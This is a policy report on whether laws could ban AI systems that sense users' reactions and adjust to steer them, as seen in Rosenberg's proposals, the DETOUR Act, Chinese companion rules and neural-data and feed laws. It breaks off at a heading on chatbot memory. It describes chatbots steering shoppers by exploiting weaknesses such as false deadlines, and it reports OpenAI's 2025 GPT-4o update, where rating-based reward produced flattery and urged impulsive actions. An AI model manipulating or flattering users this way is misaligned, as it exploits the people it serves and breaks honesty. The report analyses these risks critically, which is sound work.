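# Could the law ban AI feedback loops around users?

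## What a control loop around a user is

A control loop is a repeated cycle in which a system measures something, compares the measurement with a target, and acts to close the gap. Engineers build these loops into ovens, aircraft and chemical plants. Some researchers argue that AI products can run the same cycle on their users by sensing how a person reacts, adjusting what they present next, and repeating this until the person buys something, believes a claim or keeps using the product. A few of these researchers want the law to ban this outright. Other people would restrict the data used in the cycle, ban only harmful influence, or outlaw particular design features, and some think existing law is enough.

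The question is more pressing now that chatbots carry advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week.

### From the thermostat to the sales chatbot

The textbook example of a control loop is the thermostat. A homeowner sets a target of 20 degrees. A thermometer, which is the sensor, reads 18. The thermostat, which is the controller, subtracts the reading from the target, gets two degrees, and switches on the heater. The house warms, the thermometer takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. If *r* is the target (engineers call it the reference) and *y* is the reading, the controller acts to shrink the error *e* = *r* − *y*.

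A heater on a timer, by contrast, runs from six to eight every morning, whatever the temperature indoors. Engineers call this open-loop control because the result of one action doesn't affect the next. A billboard is also open-loop, since every driver sees the same picture however they react to it.

Louis Rosenberg, an early developer of virtual reality and now chief scientist at Unanimous AI, describes a control loop with a user in place of the house. In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg (2023) describes a system that influences a user, senses the user's reaction, adjusts its tactics to persuade better, and repeats. The conversational agent is the controller. The sensor is whatever picks up the reaction. It may detect only the typed reply, but a product with a microphone and camera could also detect tone of voice, facial expression and pupil width. The target comes from a third party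 such as a company or a government. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, calls this target the "influence objective". In one example, a sponsor pays to have a particular person walk into a particular store and buy a particular product.

Suppose a mattress company runs a chatbot whose target is a sale. The chatbot's first message mentions the ten-year guarantee (influence). The shopper replies that the price is too high, and the chatbot reads the reply (sensing). It classes price as the obstacle and brings up monthly payments in its next message (adjustment). If the shopper then asks about delivery, a sale looks closer and the chatbot continues with that approach. If the shopper hesitates again, the chatbot offers a discount that ends tonight.

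Rosenberg acknowledges that any competent salesperson does all this, and that people usually call the four steps a conversation. But he argues that the machine will do it better. It can detect facial movements too slight for a human to notice, it may hold a file on the customer, and its makers can train it on sales tactics and psychology. These were forecasts in 2023. Rosenberg supported them with research on reading faces and a program that had learned to bluff at the board game Stratego, but neither is direct evidence that chatbots outsell people.

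The thermostat analogy is also inexact in two ways that matter for drafting a law. First, a thermostat switches the heater off at a set temperature. A loop that works towards a sale also has a stopping point, but one that works towards more time spent in an app has none short of the user's whole day. Second, a thermostat compares the temperature with a target, while a chatbot can respond to what a user wrote without comparing anything with a target. If responding were enough, every chatbot would be a control loop. A commenter under *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum post about limiting systems that improve themselves, argued that feeding a model's output back to it as input closes the loop only if something also evaluates that output against an objective and feeds the evaluation back. On that view, a chatbot that simply answers one question about mattresses and then another is not a control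 loop. It becomes one when some part of the system estimates how far off the sale is and shapes the next message to bring it nearer. In a chatbot built on a language model, that part need not be a separate component. A line in the operator's instructions, which the customer never sees, may be enough.

### Three time scales

A system can adjust to people quickly or slowly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes a chatbot that adapts within the current conversation, one that retrieves stored information about the user, and one whose developers change the model's parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour). In this report, the first two are the inner loop, because they adjust to one person, and the third is the outer loop, because it adjusts the product for everybody. A chatbot does not retrain on every chat,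 but people often confuse the two loops and may think it does. A model with fixed parameters can still take part in a loop through its memory or the transcript of the current conversation.

The shortest loop fits inside one conversation. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a person who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). Someone shopping for a tent might ask what it weighs, object that it looks small, and get an answer to that objection. The model does not change during the conversation, but each reply can draw on the whole transcript so far. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) reports that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. A loop could therefore run within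 the sponsored conversation, but it could not draw on those earlier chats. A sponsored agent that only answers questions about the tent is not a control loop, but it becomes one if its operator has set it to steer each answer towards a purchase.

A longer loop runs from session to session and needs stored information. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products each user sees, have worked this way for years. They usually predict what the user will click or watch, and they use each click to inform the next prediction. OpenAI's ordinary ads are an everyday example. According to OpenAI's *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (2026), the Filipino edition of its announcement, the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with ads. Somebody researching recipes may therefore see ads for meal kits or grocery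 delivery. If that person hides the meal kit ad and clicks on the grocery ad, later ads can reflect those choices. OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it lets users turn ad personalisation off.

Personalisation is broader than control. It means fitting output to what a company knows about a person, whether or not anyone wants to change that person. Remembering that a user is vegetarian is personalisation, but it is closer to control to remember that the user gives way when told that stock is running low. In *Conversational Agents*, Rosenberg expects systems to keep this kind of record, noting whether facts, emotional appeals or the fear of missing out work best on a given individual, though he names no product that does so.

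Chatbots may also close this loop more tightly than feeds do. A feed observes which of the available items a person picks. A chatbot can ask a question, learn about a worry, a plan or a family quarrel, and write a response to it instead of choosing from existing posts. Li and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis about design and do not claim to have measured a larger effect.

The slowest loop runs through the whole user base and is driven by two techniques, reinforcement learning and A/B testing. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. When the reward comes partly from users' ratings, anyone who presses the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer slightly influences the next version. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to version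 A or version B and compares what the two groups do.

OpenAI has described a case in which this went wrong. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that this change and several others together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. Influence, sensing and adjustment were all present, although nobody at OpenAI had asked for a model that flattered users and its published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy.

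Meta has used the outer loop to improve advertising. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write ads that people click on. They used old Facebook ads for which the advertiser had tried several texts with the same picture and audience. In each pair of texts, they counted the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as better. They trained a second model on these pairs to score any ad text, then used reinforcement learning to train the writing model to score highly, with penalties for drifting too far from the original model and for writing long texts. For ten weeks in early 2024, they tested the result on 34,849 advertisers in the United States, half with the new model and half with a model that had only learned to imitate well-made ads. The click-through rate was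 6.7 per cent higher for advertisers with the new model, a gap that chance alone would produce about three times in a hundred.

The Facebook users in that experiment never conversed with the text-writing model, and it did not tailor ads to individual users. Advertisers decided which of its suggestions to run. Jiang and colleagues also report only one turn of the loop: they used old clicks to train a new model, and that model led to more clicks. A continuing loop would use the new clicks in the next round of training. The researchers trained on clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which advertisers mostly want but which are too rare to give a steady signal. A law that defined the forbidden target as a sale would not have covered this training.

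### Who sets the target

In *What worries me about AI* (2018), the Google researcher François Chollet described the same structure in social networks. He argued that the companies running them can both perceive users, through their likes, messages and status updates, and act on them, by deciding what appears in the newsfeed. A company with both abilities can observe its users and keep changing what they see until they adopt the opinions or behaviour it wants. Reinforcement learning, he pointed out, is the branch of AI designed to solve this kind of problem. Without perception, the company would be running an open loop, as in old-fashioned propaganda.

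Chollet did not think most products were dangerous. He thought the threat required most of four conditions: the product both perceives users and acts on them; it is central to people's lives, with typical users spending several hours a day on it; it has a social side, so that other people's approval and scorn can help steer users; and the business gains from manipulating users or keeping them on the product longer. Amazon's product recommendations did not qualify because they are too small a part of anyone's day. Search engines could in principle bias their results, but Chollet expected competition to prevent this, since a dissatisfied user can easily switch.

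A sales chatbot meets the first and last conditions, but it lacks the crowd, and few people spend hours a day with one. Chollet also foresaw another route, in which an algorithm identifies what has shifted the views of people with similar profiles and eventually writes the most effective content for a specific person itself. Meta's ad-writing tool writes content, but for everyone at once.

Chollet's remedy is to let the user choose the goal. *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, a blog post about his essay, quotes his conclusions that the user should stay fully in control of the algorithm's objectives and use it as a tool, like a search engine. He wanted newsfeeds to disclose what they optimise for, let users set it, display the time spent, and offer a daily limit past which the algorithm would work to get the user off the feed. That last feature is itself a control loop around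 a user, but Chollet accepts it because the user has set the target.

This test sorts the easy cases well. A language tutor that gives simpler sentences after a mistake passes, and the mattress chatbot fails. GPT-4o's flattery is harder to classify, because users supplied the signal themselves through their ratings and nobody chose flattery as a goal. Earlier rounds of a loop also affect what people choose. Li and colleagues draw on media research to argue that repeatedly selecting something may reflect a prior taste, the influence of previous exposure, or both, and that the same may hold for what users ask a chatbot. If so, a user's stated goal becomes weaker evidence of independence the longer the loop runs.

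A loop can also fail the test without being manipulative. Li and colleagues call influence manipulative only when it exploits vulnerabilities or hides its purpose, and they note that people often benefit when good reasons change their minds. An openly labelled sales agent that gives accurate answers may do its customer no wrong, even though the customer did not choose its target.

### What the drafters of a ban must settle

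A ban must describe the conduct it forbids, and because systems adjust to users on different time scales, the wording determines which ones it covers. A rule against adjusting to users in real time would cover the mattress chatbot but not Meta's ad writer, which changed between versions. A rule against any adjustment to users' reactions would also cover the language tutor. Rosenberg (2026) would forbid closed loops meant to talk users into anything they had not asked for help with. Even where users had asked, he would allow such loops only in medicine, health and education, case by case and if the user opts in. His proposal does not specify who would be held responsible for a breach, how anyone would prove it or what the penalty would be.

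Liability is hard to assign because several firms may share one loop. A sponsored agent involves the advertiser who wants the sale, the company that runs the chatbot, and sometimes a separate developer that trained the model. The advertiser may know nothing about how the model was trained, and the developer may not know what product the agent is selling.

Drafters must also decide what a regulator or claimant has to show about intention and harm. Fraud generally requires an intention to deceive, whereas a speeding fine requires neither a bad motive nor an accident. An outright ban similarly forbids a practice in all circumstances, without proof of harm in the particular case. If the law required proof of intent, it would probably have allowed the GPT-4o update. Requiring proof of harm would also be a problem, because the cause may be unclear. Li and colleagues note that if a person grows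 lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing to the loneliness, the person may have turned to it because they were lonely, or both.

Evidence is also a problem. Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, yet over many sessions the replies may make every other explanation harder for the user to consider. A court that read each reply on its own would find nothing wrong. It would do better with the full history of the conversations, the stored profile, the operator's instructions and the reward used in training, but the company holds nearly all of these. The law therefore has to specify whether the accuser must obtain this material or the company must produce it, and how sure the court must be before it finds a breach.

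The penalty might be a fine, compensation to users, or an order to delete stored profiles or withdraw a model. A fine will deter a firm that simply weighs costs against gains only if it exceeds the gain from the practice divided by the chance of getting caught. If regulators detect one forbidden loop in ten, the fine must exceed ten times what the loop earned.

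## The case for banning the loop itself

Rosenberg has argued for a ban since 2023, and his proposal has expanded over time. His 2023 paper suggested that regulators should at least consider stopping platforms from "closing the loop" around users "for persuasive purposes". His article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, similarly demanded that AI systems not use people's real-time reactions to persuade them. Both versions cover only loops meant to persuade. Neither would forbid a tutor from closing a loop by noticing a pupil's mistakes and adjusting the next exercise, because the purpose is to teach.

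By 2026 the proposed ban no longer depended on the loop's purpose. Rosenberg wrote in VentureBeat that conversational agents "should not be allowed to form control loops around users". That sentence makes no exception for teaching, for medicine or for people who want an agent to steer them. It also doesn't mention real time, so it would cover a loop that runs from one session to the next through stored memories. It is narrower in one respect, because it covers only conversational agents and so leaves out video feeds. Rosenberg's essay of January 2026, which has opt-in exceptions for medicine, health and education, falls between this version and the earlier one.

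Taken literally, the three wordings treat the same products quite differently:

| Product | 2023 paper | January 2026 essay | VentureBeat article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress chatbot working towards a sale | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Budgeting coach that talks a user out of impulse buys, at the user's request | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Stop-smoking coach, with opt-in | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
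| Language tutor that adapts to mistakes | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps only with opt-in | Banned |
| Video feed that learns how to hold attention | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |

The budgeting coach passes Chollet's test because its user chose the target, but none of the essay's exceptions allow it.

The VentureBeat wording is probably shorthand. The same article describes AI glasses and earbuds as prosthetics that form a feedback loop with the wearer, and predicts they will be so useful that people without them will be at a disadvantage. A ban on every loop would prohibit those products as well as the abuses. Most of the article is about agents that pursue a sponsor's objective, and the January essay is the better guide to what Rosenberg wants.

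### Why rules about messages fall short

The argument for a ban starts with how a control loop uses a person's resistance. A television advertisement repeats the same words to a sceptical viewer, so scepticism works as a defence. A control loop measures that scepticism to detect which argument failed, and can try another in the next message. This is why Rosenberg thinks adaptive influence differs in kind from a fixed advertisement, however well the advertiser has chosen the audience.

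Rules about content miss the difference because every message may be true. Suppose the mattress company has two honest messages, one about the guarantee and one about monthly payments. Half the shoppers worry about quality, and 30 per cent of them buy after hearing about the guarantee but only 10 per cent after hearing about payments. The other half worry about money, and for them the figures are reversed. If the company shows everybody the same message, it sells to 20 per cent of shoppers. If a chatbot finds out what each shopper worries about and chooses the message accordingly, the company sells to 30 per cent, an increase of half. A regulator who read every transcript would not find a false sentence.

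A loop scored on sales does not favour useful answers over ones that play on a fear. A shopper who worries about money and hears about monthly payments has received a useful answer. But if a particular shopper gives way when told that an offer ends tonight, the loop will settle on that tactic. A regulator can forbid false deadlines, but the system is still scored on sales and can find another weakness to exploit. I think that is the best reason to regulate the loop as well as the tricks it discovers.

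Rosenberg's chapter on augmented reality has a stranger example. A man wearing AI glasses sits in a coffeehouse, and while he looks away, the glasses add a photorealistic couple at the next table. The couple chat until his gaze and pupils show that he is listening, then turn to the car they have just bought. Without him saying a word, they talk about performance if he perks up at the engine, and move on if his attention drifts during the part about the sound system. However, much of the wrong here lies in the fake couple, and a rule requiring sponsors to label simulated people would deal with that without banning loops.

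The claim about a difference in kind is also weaker for the outer loop, because advertisers tested headlines against each other long before computers. Meta's ad-writing model does the same thing faster.

### The salesperson and the teacher

The law lets salespeople and teachers adjust to their customers and pupils, but Rosenberg argues that an AI agent and its user are unequal in ways that two people are not. A customer learns nothing from the agent's face, because the operator chooses what expression it shows. A customer may also believe they have dealt with five unrelated assistants when a single platform has kept a record of all five. And while a salesperson talks to one customer at a time, a platform can use what it learns across all its conversations.

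These are mostly differences of degree, since an experienced salesperson with a good memory and a card index has some of the same advantages. The differences are also at least as good a reason to limit cameras and stored profiles as to ban loops.

The stronger part of the reply is that the loop may serve a goal other than the user's. A teacher works towards something the pupil came for. A salesperson may not be working towards what the customer wants, but customers know this when they enter the shop and can discount the advice. Users have more reason to trust an assistant that has given them reliable directions and reminders all morning, and Rosenberg warns in VentureBeat that they may not notice when its objective changes from helping them to influencing them.

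This supports a ban on goals that users did not request, as in the January essay, but gives no reason to ban the tutor. It also leaves some doubt about whether to ban the openly labelled sales agent, partly because Rosenberg concedes in the augmented-reality chapter that using AI to upsell customers "is not a societal threat". He worries more there that the same tactics will spread propaganda and disinformation. A legislature that agreed might regulate political persuasion before sales.

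### Labels and limits on reading emotions

Rosenberg would add other rules to the ban. Agents would have to tell users whenever they began promoting something for a third party. The chapter adds that agents should name the sponsor and look different from human representatives. In the January essay, Rosenberg would prefer to outlaw conversational advertising altogether. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, also wants the law to separate commercial from non-commercial conversation, and would prohibit undisclosed promotion in exchanges that resemble a personal relationship.

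Disclosure does not stop a feedback loop. A sponsored agent in ChatGPT can be labelled as such and still work towards a sale. A user who sees the label knows roughly what a customer in a shop knows, that the other party is selling something.

The 2023 paper suggested barring platforms from tracking users' emotional reactions in real time through voice, facial expressions or other biometrics. The 2026 chapter is milder here, calling for limits on collecting and using emotional data and for clear notice whenever a device monitors a user's reactions. It would also stop platforms from keeping records of users' movements and behaviour, and would outlaw avatars that copy the user's facial features to gain trust.

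Rules like these would remove some of the loop's sensors. They would not stop the mattress chatbot, which needs only a typed complaint about the price. The CEPA article tries to close this gap by covering verbal reactions too, but every chatbot has to respond to words. The law could then distinguish lawful from unlawful conduct only by the purpose of the response, which is another reason dropping purpose from the ban is a problem.

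### The DETOUR Act

In the United States, a series of failed bills came close to regulating the optimisation itself. They grew out of an experiment on nearly 700,000 Facebook users, in which researchers altered news feeds to study the emotional effect. In 2014, Senator Mark Warner asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate the experiment, according to Augusta Free Press' *Senators introduce bill to ban manipulative dark patterns*. Warner and Senator Deb Fischer later introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, and reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023. Both later versions would have covered only services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period.

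The *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (U.S. Congress, 2021) would have made it unlawful "to subdivide or segment consumers of online services into groups" for behavioural or psychological research without each user's informed consent. Agreeing to general terms of service would not have counted as consent, and children could not have consented at all. Companies would have had to tell participants the general purpose of the research at least every 90 days, and to publish any experiments meant to increase engagement or turn visitors into buyers. A review board could have rejected an experiment, but the company would have appointed that board, and Senator Mark Warner's office (2023) described the equivalent body in the later bill as internal.

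The 2021 bill defined research as the study of "overt or observable actions or mental phenomena inferred from behavior", which describes nearly every A/B test. The bill provided for a list of harmless practices, including minor changes to style, layout or text based on tests of consumer preferences. This protected the resulting changes, but the text does not clearly excuse a company from seeking consent for the tests themselves. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* objected to similar wording as a massive extension of the FTC's authority.

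U.S. Congress' *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023) narrowed the definition of research to studies involving interventions that the researcher had designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". The Facebook experiment would still have qualified. The 2021 definition would have covered the A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update, but the 2023 definition probably would not, because nobody at OpenAI had set out to change users' emotions. The narrower definition would also have excluded tests of which checkout page sells more, unless their designers were trying to affect emotions.

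Neither version was well suited to the loop that worries Rosenberg most. The consent rule applied when a company sorted users into groups, but a chatbot can adapt to one shopper without forming any. The bills also allowed experiments with consent and the board's approval, so they were not an outright ban. LegiScan's *DETOUR Act* (2021) records that the 2021 bill died in committee, and AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023) lists its successor as defunct.

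### China's rules on addiction and psychological control

China has had rules of this kind since 1 March 2022, when its provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect. Article 8 (DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022) requires providers to check their models regularly and bars them from setting up models that break the law or offend against ethics, for instance by leading users into addiction or excessive spending. The prohibition applies to the model, so a regulator does not need to find fault with a particular video or post.

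What counts as inducing addiction is less clear. In *短视频沉迷中的智能推荐算法反思与规制*, Yang and Pan (2025) describe short-video recommendation as a closed loop of profiling, reinforced delivery and immediate feedback. They complain that the standards for holding anyone responsible for an algorithm remain vague.

A second set of rules covers services that imitate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Five government bodies issued these measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, translated the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). In that translation, Article 10 forbids providers to make it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or lead them into addiction or dependence. This comes close to banning the target of a control loop, and it does not require proof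 that the provider achieved the goal.

Article 8 prohibits pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also prohibits psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate interests. If a companion app began flattering its users by accident, as GPT-4o did, Article 10 might not apply because nobody had chosen that goal. Article 8 could still apply, but only after the flattery had damaged somebody's relationships.

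The measures leave out customer service, question answering, work assistants and education where these involve no continuing emotional interaction, so an ordinary mattress chatbot or language tutor falls outside them. The boundary depends on what counts as emotional interaction. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the measures were still in draft. A system would meet it by satisfying any two of three criteria: it actively recognises emotions, the results affect its output, and it has a structured empathetic style. The first two amount to sensing and adjustment, so Hong's test would cover much of a control loop, though it has no criterion for a target. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) still finds the definitions in the final measures inadequate.

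China's rules also require some loops. When a provider finds signs of excessive dependence in a user, it must display a prominent reminder that the conversation comes from an AI. When it notices extreme emotions, it must promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. Both duties involve sensing a person's state and acting to change it. Rosenberg's VentureBeat wording would forbid them, and a strict ban on reading emotions would make them hard to carry out.

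The draft restricted the outer loop more than the final text does. According to Singer and Sheehan, it required providers to get each user's separate consent before training a model on that user's interactions. They expected the government to soften or remove this requirement. The final text requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information.

The fines are small enough that a large company could earn them back in minutes. Digital Policy Alert gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches of Article 8 of the 2022 provisions where no other law sets a penalty. These fines apply in serious cases or when a company refuses to correct the problem. The 2026 measures use the same range, about $1,500 to $15,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), but double the maximum when a breach endangers life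 or health and causes harm. Authorities can also suspend new registrations or shut down a service, which is a much more serious threat.

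## Cutting off the data: brain signals, emotions, viewing history and chatbot memory

A feedback loop can't work without data about the user, so several laws restrict what a system may learn about its user, whatever the system's goal. This appeals to regulators because data is easier to check than purpose. They can show that a chatbot used a brain recording or last month's conversations by tracing its inputs, whereas to show that it is steering somebody towards a purchase, they must work out what it is optimising for.

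The earliest of these laws covered brain signals. Later ones covered faces and voices, then viewing history and chatbot memory. Few people wear a brain-reading headset while shopping, but nearly everyone who uses social media leaves a viewing history.

### Brain signals

Neuromarketing uses measurements of the brain and body to study how people react to products and advertisements. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows which brain regions become more active by tracking changes in blood oxygen, which take several seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It is much faster than fMRI but locates activity only roughly. Companies often add eye tracking and measurements of sweat.

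In *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, Knutson and colleagues (2007) scanned 26 adults with fMRI while showing them a product, then its price, and asking whether they would buy it. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, rose when people saw products they liked. The insula, which often responds to unpleasant things, became more active when the price was too high. These signals helped predict purchases even after the researchers accounted for what participants said about the product and price. But one region can be active in several mental states, so an active insula doesn't prove that somebody dislikes a price.

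Neuromarketing mostly belongs to the outer loop, because people aren't in a brain scanner when they shop. A company measures a few dozen volunteers, edits the advertisement and shows the new version to everyone. A headset or earbuds with electrodes could bring the same measurements into the inner loop by letting a system adjust to one wearer as they react. A consent rule protects that wearer, but not the millions of people who see an advertisement tuned on paid volunteers, because the company never measured their brains.

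France protects both groups, at least from brain scanners. Since 2011, Article 16-14 of its Civil Code has allowed brain imaging only for medicine, scientific research and expert evidence in court, and in 2021 parliament excluded functional imaging from the courtroom. An advertiser therefore can't scan even a willing volunteer. The permitted uses also require written consent. A company might get round the rule by presenting a marketing study as scientific research, or by using EEG and arguing that a trace of voltages is not an image.

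Chile took a broader but less definite approach. In October 2021 it amended its constitution to require that technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires legislation to give special protection to brain activity and the information drawn from it, but does not itself ban any use.

The Supreme Court of Chile applied the amendment in August 2023, in a case against Emotiv, an American maker of EEG headsets. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, brought the case. He had bought a headset and used it with a free licence. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without paying for a better licence. The company replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. The court held that such research needed specific and express consent, and that accepting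 general terms was not enough. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. A company that obtained specific and express consent from each user could presumably still keep and study the recordings.

American states have mostly added neural data, meaning information recorded from the brain or nervous system, to their existing privacy laws. Colorado was first, in 2024. Skladany's *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* describes its amendment as requiring explicit consent before anyone uses a person's neural data. That may overstate the law's reach, because its definition covers biological data, including neural data, only if someone uses or intends to use it for identification. A headset that scores how much its wearer enjoyed an advertisement does not need to identify anyone, so on a literal reading the law may not apply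 to it.

| Place | What the rule covers | Ban or consent |
|---|---|---|
| France, since 2011 | Brain imaging | Ban on all uses except medicine, research and court evidence |
| Chile, since 2021 | Brain activity and information drawn from it | No specific ban; the Supreme Court required express consent for research |
| Colorado, since 2024 | Neural data used for identification | Consent beforehand |
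| California, since 2025 | Neural data measured directly | No consent needed, but users can tell a company to limit some uses |
| Montana, since 2025 | Data from devices that measure the nervous system | Consent beforehand |
| Connecticut, since July 2026 | Data from the central nervous system | Consent beforehand |

Only the French rule bars an advertiser from using a sensor on people who consent to it. The American laws also do not cover the nervous system's visible effects. California's law excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, and Montana's lists pupil dilation as non-neural information. In Rosenberg's coffeehouse example, the glasses track the man's gaze and pupils, so neither law would treat those readings as neural data.

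Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, goes further and argues that governments should ban non-consensual neural, biometric and sensory monitoring instead of regulating it. She also wants a right not to be nudged towards behaviour that serves corporate ends. Her ban would still allow monitoring that users agreed to, and users of a brain-reading headset have to agree to some monitoring or the product won't work. Someone who agrees to the recording to get a meditation score may not realise that the company could use the same signal to choose their advertisements. Asking for separate consent for each purpose, as the Chilean court required for research, deals with that problem better than a single button at set-up.

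### Faces and voices

The EU's AI Act comes closer to banning a sensor outright. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if an employee consents.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or gait. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban is narrow. It stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but not whether its customers are. The guidelines also exclude the analysis of written text, because the words somebody writes are not biometric data.

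The preamble to the Act gives two reasons for the prohibition. Emotion recognition is unreliable, partly because people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. Workers and pupils are also in a weak position, since refusing an employer or a school can have serious consequences for them. The legislators left out consumers because they can usually walk away. The Act protects consumers through lighter duties instead. Operators of emotion recognition systems must tell the people exposed to them, and the Act classes these systems as high-risk, so they must meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight.

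This leaves out consumers, the most important group for control loops because they are normally the people a sponsor wants to influence. They can refuse these systems only if they know what is happening, and a notice that a device reads emotions gives them little information about how it uses the readings. The Act's separate bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities might cover some of these systems, but only those that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

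The argument about reliability is also weaker here, because a sales loop can work without identifying anyone's feelings correctly, whereas an employer who disciplines a worker for looking bored needs the system to be right about boredom. If wider pupils tend to precede a purchase, the system can use them whether the shopper is excited or the room is dark. A developer might even train a model to predict the likelihood of a sale directly from pupil width, and argue that it never infers an emotion.

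A 2026 bill in the Kentucky Legislature defines emotional recognition algorithms more broadly, as AI that "detects and interprets human emotional signals in text, video, audio" or a mixture of them. This closes the gap for text, but it may cover almost any capable chatbot. A customer service chatbot that notices a complaint is angry and apologises has detected and interpreted an emotional signal.

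### Viewing history

Video feeds are personalized using what people watch, skip and like, so they don't need cameras. New York and California have tried to stop feeds from using this data about children. Both states call this a ban on "addictive feeds", but neither state's definition of the term mentions addiction, harm or time spent.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions*, an addictive feed is one that recommends, selects or prioritises several pieces of user-generated media based "in whole or in part" on "information associated with the user or the ...". Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5* gives California's definition from SB 976, which is nearly the same but adds "information provided by the user".

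Exceptions then allow platforms to use some information. Suppose a 15-year-old in New York watches four skateboarding videos to the end. The platform cannot recommend a fifth on that basis. It can show her new skateboarding videos if she subscribes to a channel that posts them or types "skateboarding" into the search box. It can also hide a channel she blocks and play the next episode of a series from the same creator. In each permitted case, the platform is responding to her request rather than using her behaviour to work out what will keep her there. This is close to Chollet's idea that users should set the goal themselves.

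The most important exception allows a platform to use information only if it is "not persistently associated with the user" and also "does not concern the user's previous interactions with media". Deleting records every night would not be enough to comply, because a like from two minutes ago is still a previous interaction. The rule therefore covers the fast loop within one session as well as the slower one across sessions.

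California's law is stricter than New York's in some ways. Both states allow results that respond to a specific search, but California does so only if the search terms are not persistently associated with the user. In California, a platform that relies on the exceptions for requested media or for the next item in a series may not play video or audio automatically. But California exempts services where users interact only through commercial transactions or product reviews, so a marketplace could still learn which mattresses a teenager lingers over.

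Because the definition forbids an input, a regulator does not have to prove that any feed is addictive. But this also makes the rule both too broad and too narrow. A feed that recommends physics lectures to a boy because he finished the last one counts as addictive, while a feed that shows every child in the state the day's ten most sensational videos does not, because it uses no information about any particular child. The definition also does not clearly prohibit the company from testing two versions of that shared feed on children and keeping whichever held them longer, which would be an outer loop with time spent as its target.

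Chatbots mostly fall outside these definitions too. Both states' definitions require media that users generated or shared, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies. A feed made entirely of videos that the platform's own AI generated might fall outside them for the same reason.

Neither law bans the practice for all children. New York lets an operator provide such a feed to a minor with verifiable parental consent, according to Counsel Stack's *Prohibition of addictive feeds*, and California has the same exception, according to CalMatters' *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act*. Adults keep their personalised feeds, so platforms have to tell adults and minors apart. Until the end of 2026, California's prohibition applies only when an operator actually knows that a user is a minor. From January 2027, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor.

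These age checks also need data. New York's final rules, published in July 2026, require large platforms to use outside age-verification systems. Vielkind (2026), in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, reports that one provider, Verifymy, can scan a person's face or look up where they have used their email address, such as with a mortgage lender. So a user must give up one kind of information before a platform may use another. The data need not go into the feed, but a law meant to reduce what companies know about people has to control what happens to that data.

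The New York rules are due to take effect on 25 January 2027. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, has asked a federal judge to block them, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January* (2026).

The EU may adopt a similar restriction. The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Datta reports in *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* that it would prohibit profiling-based recommendations for minors' accounts. Unlike the American feed laws, the proposal also covers chatbots.

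### Chatbot memory

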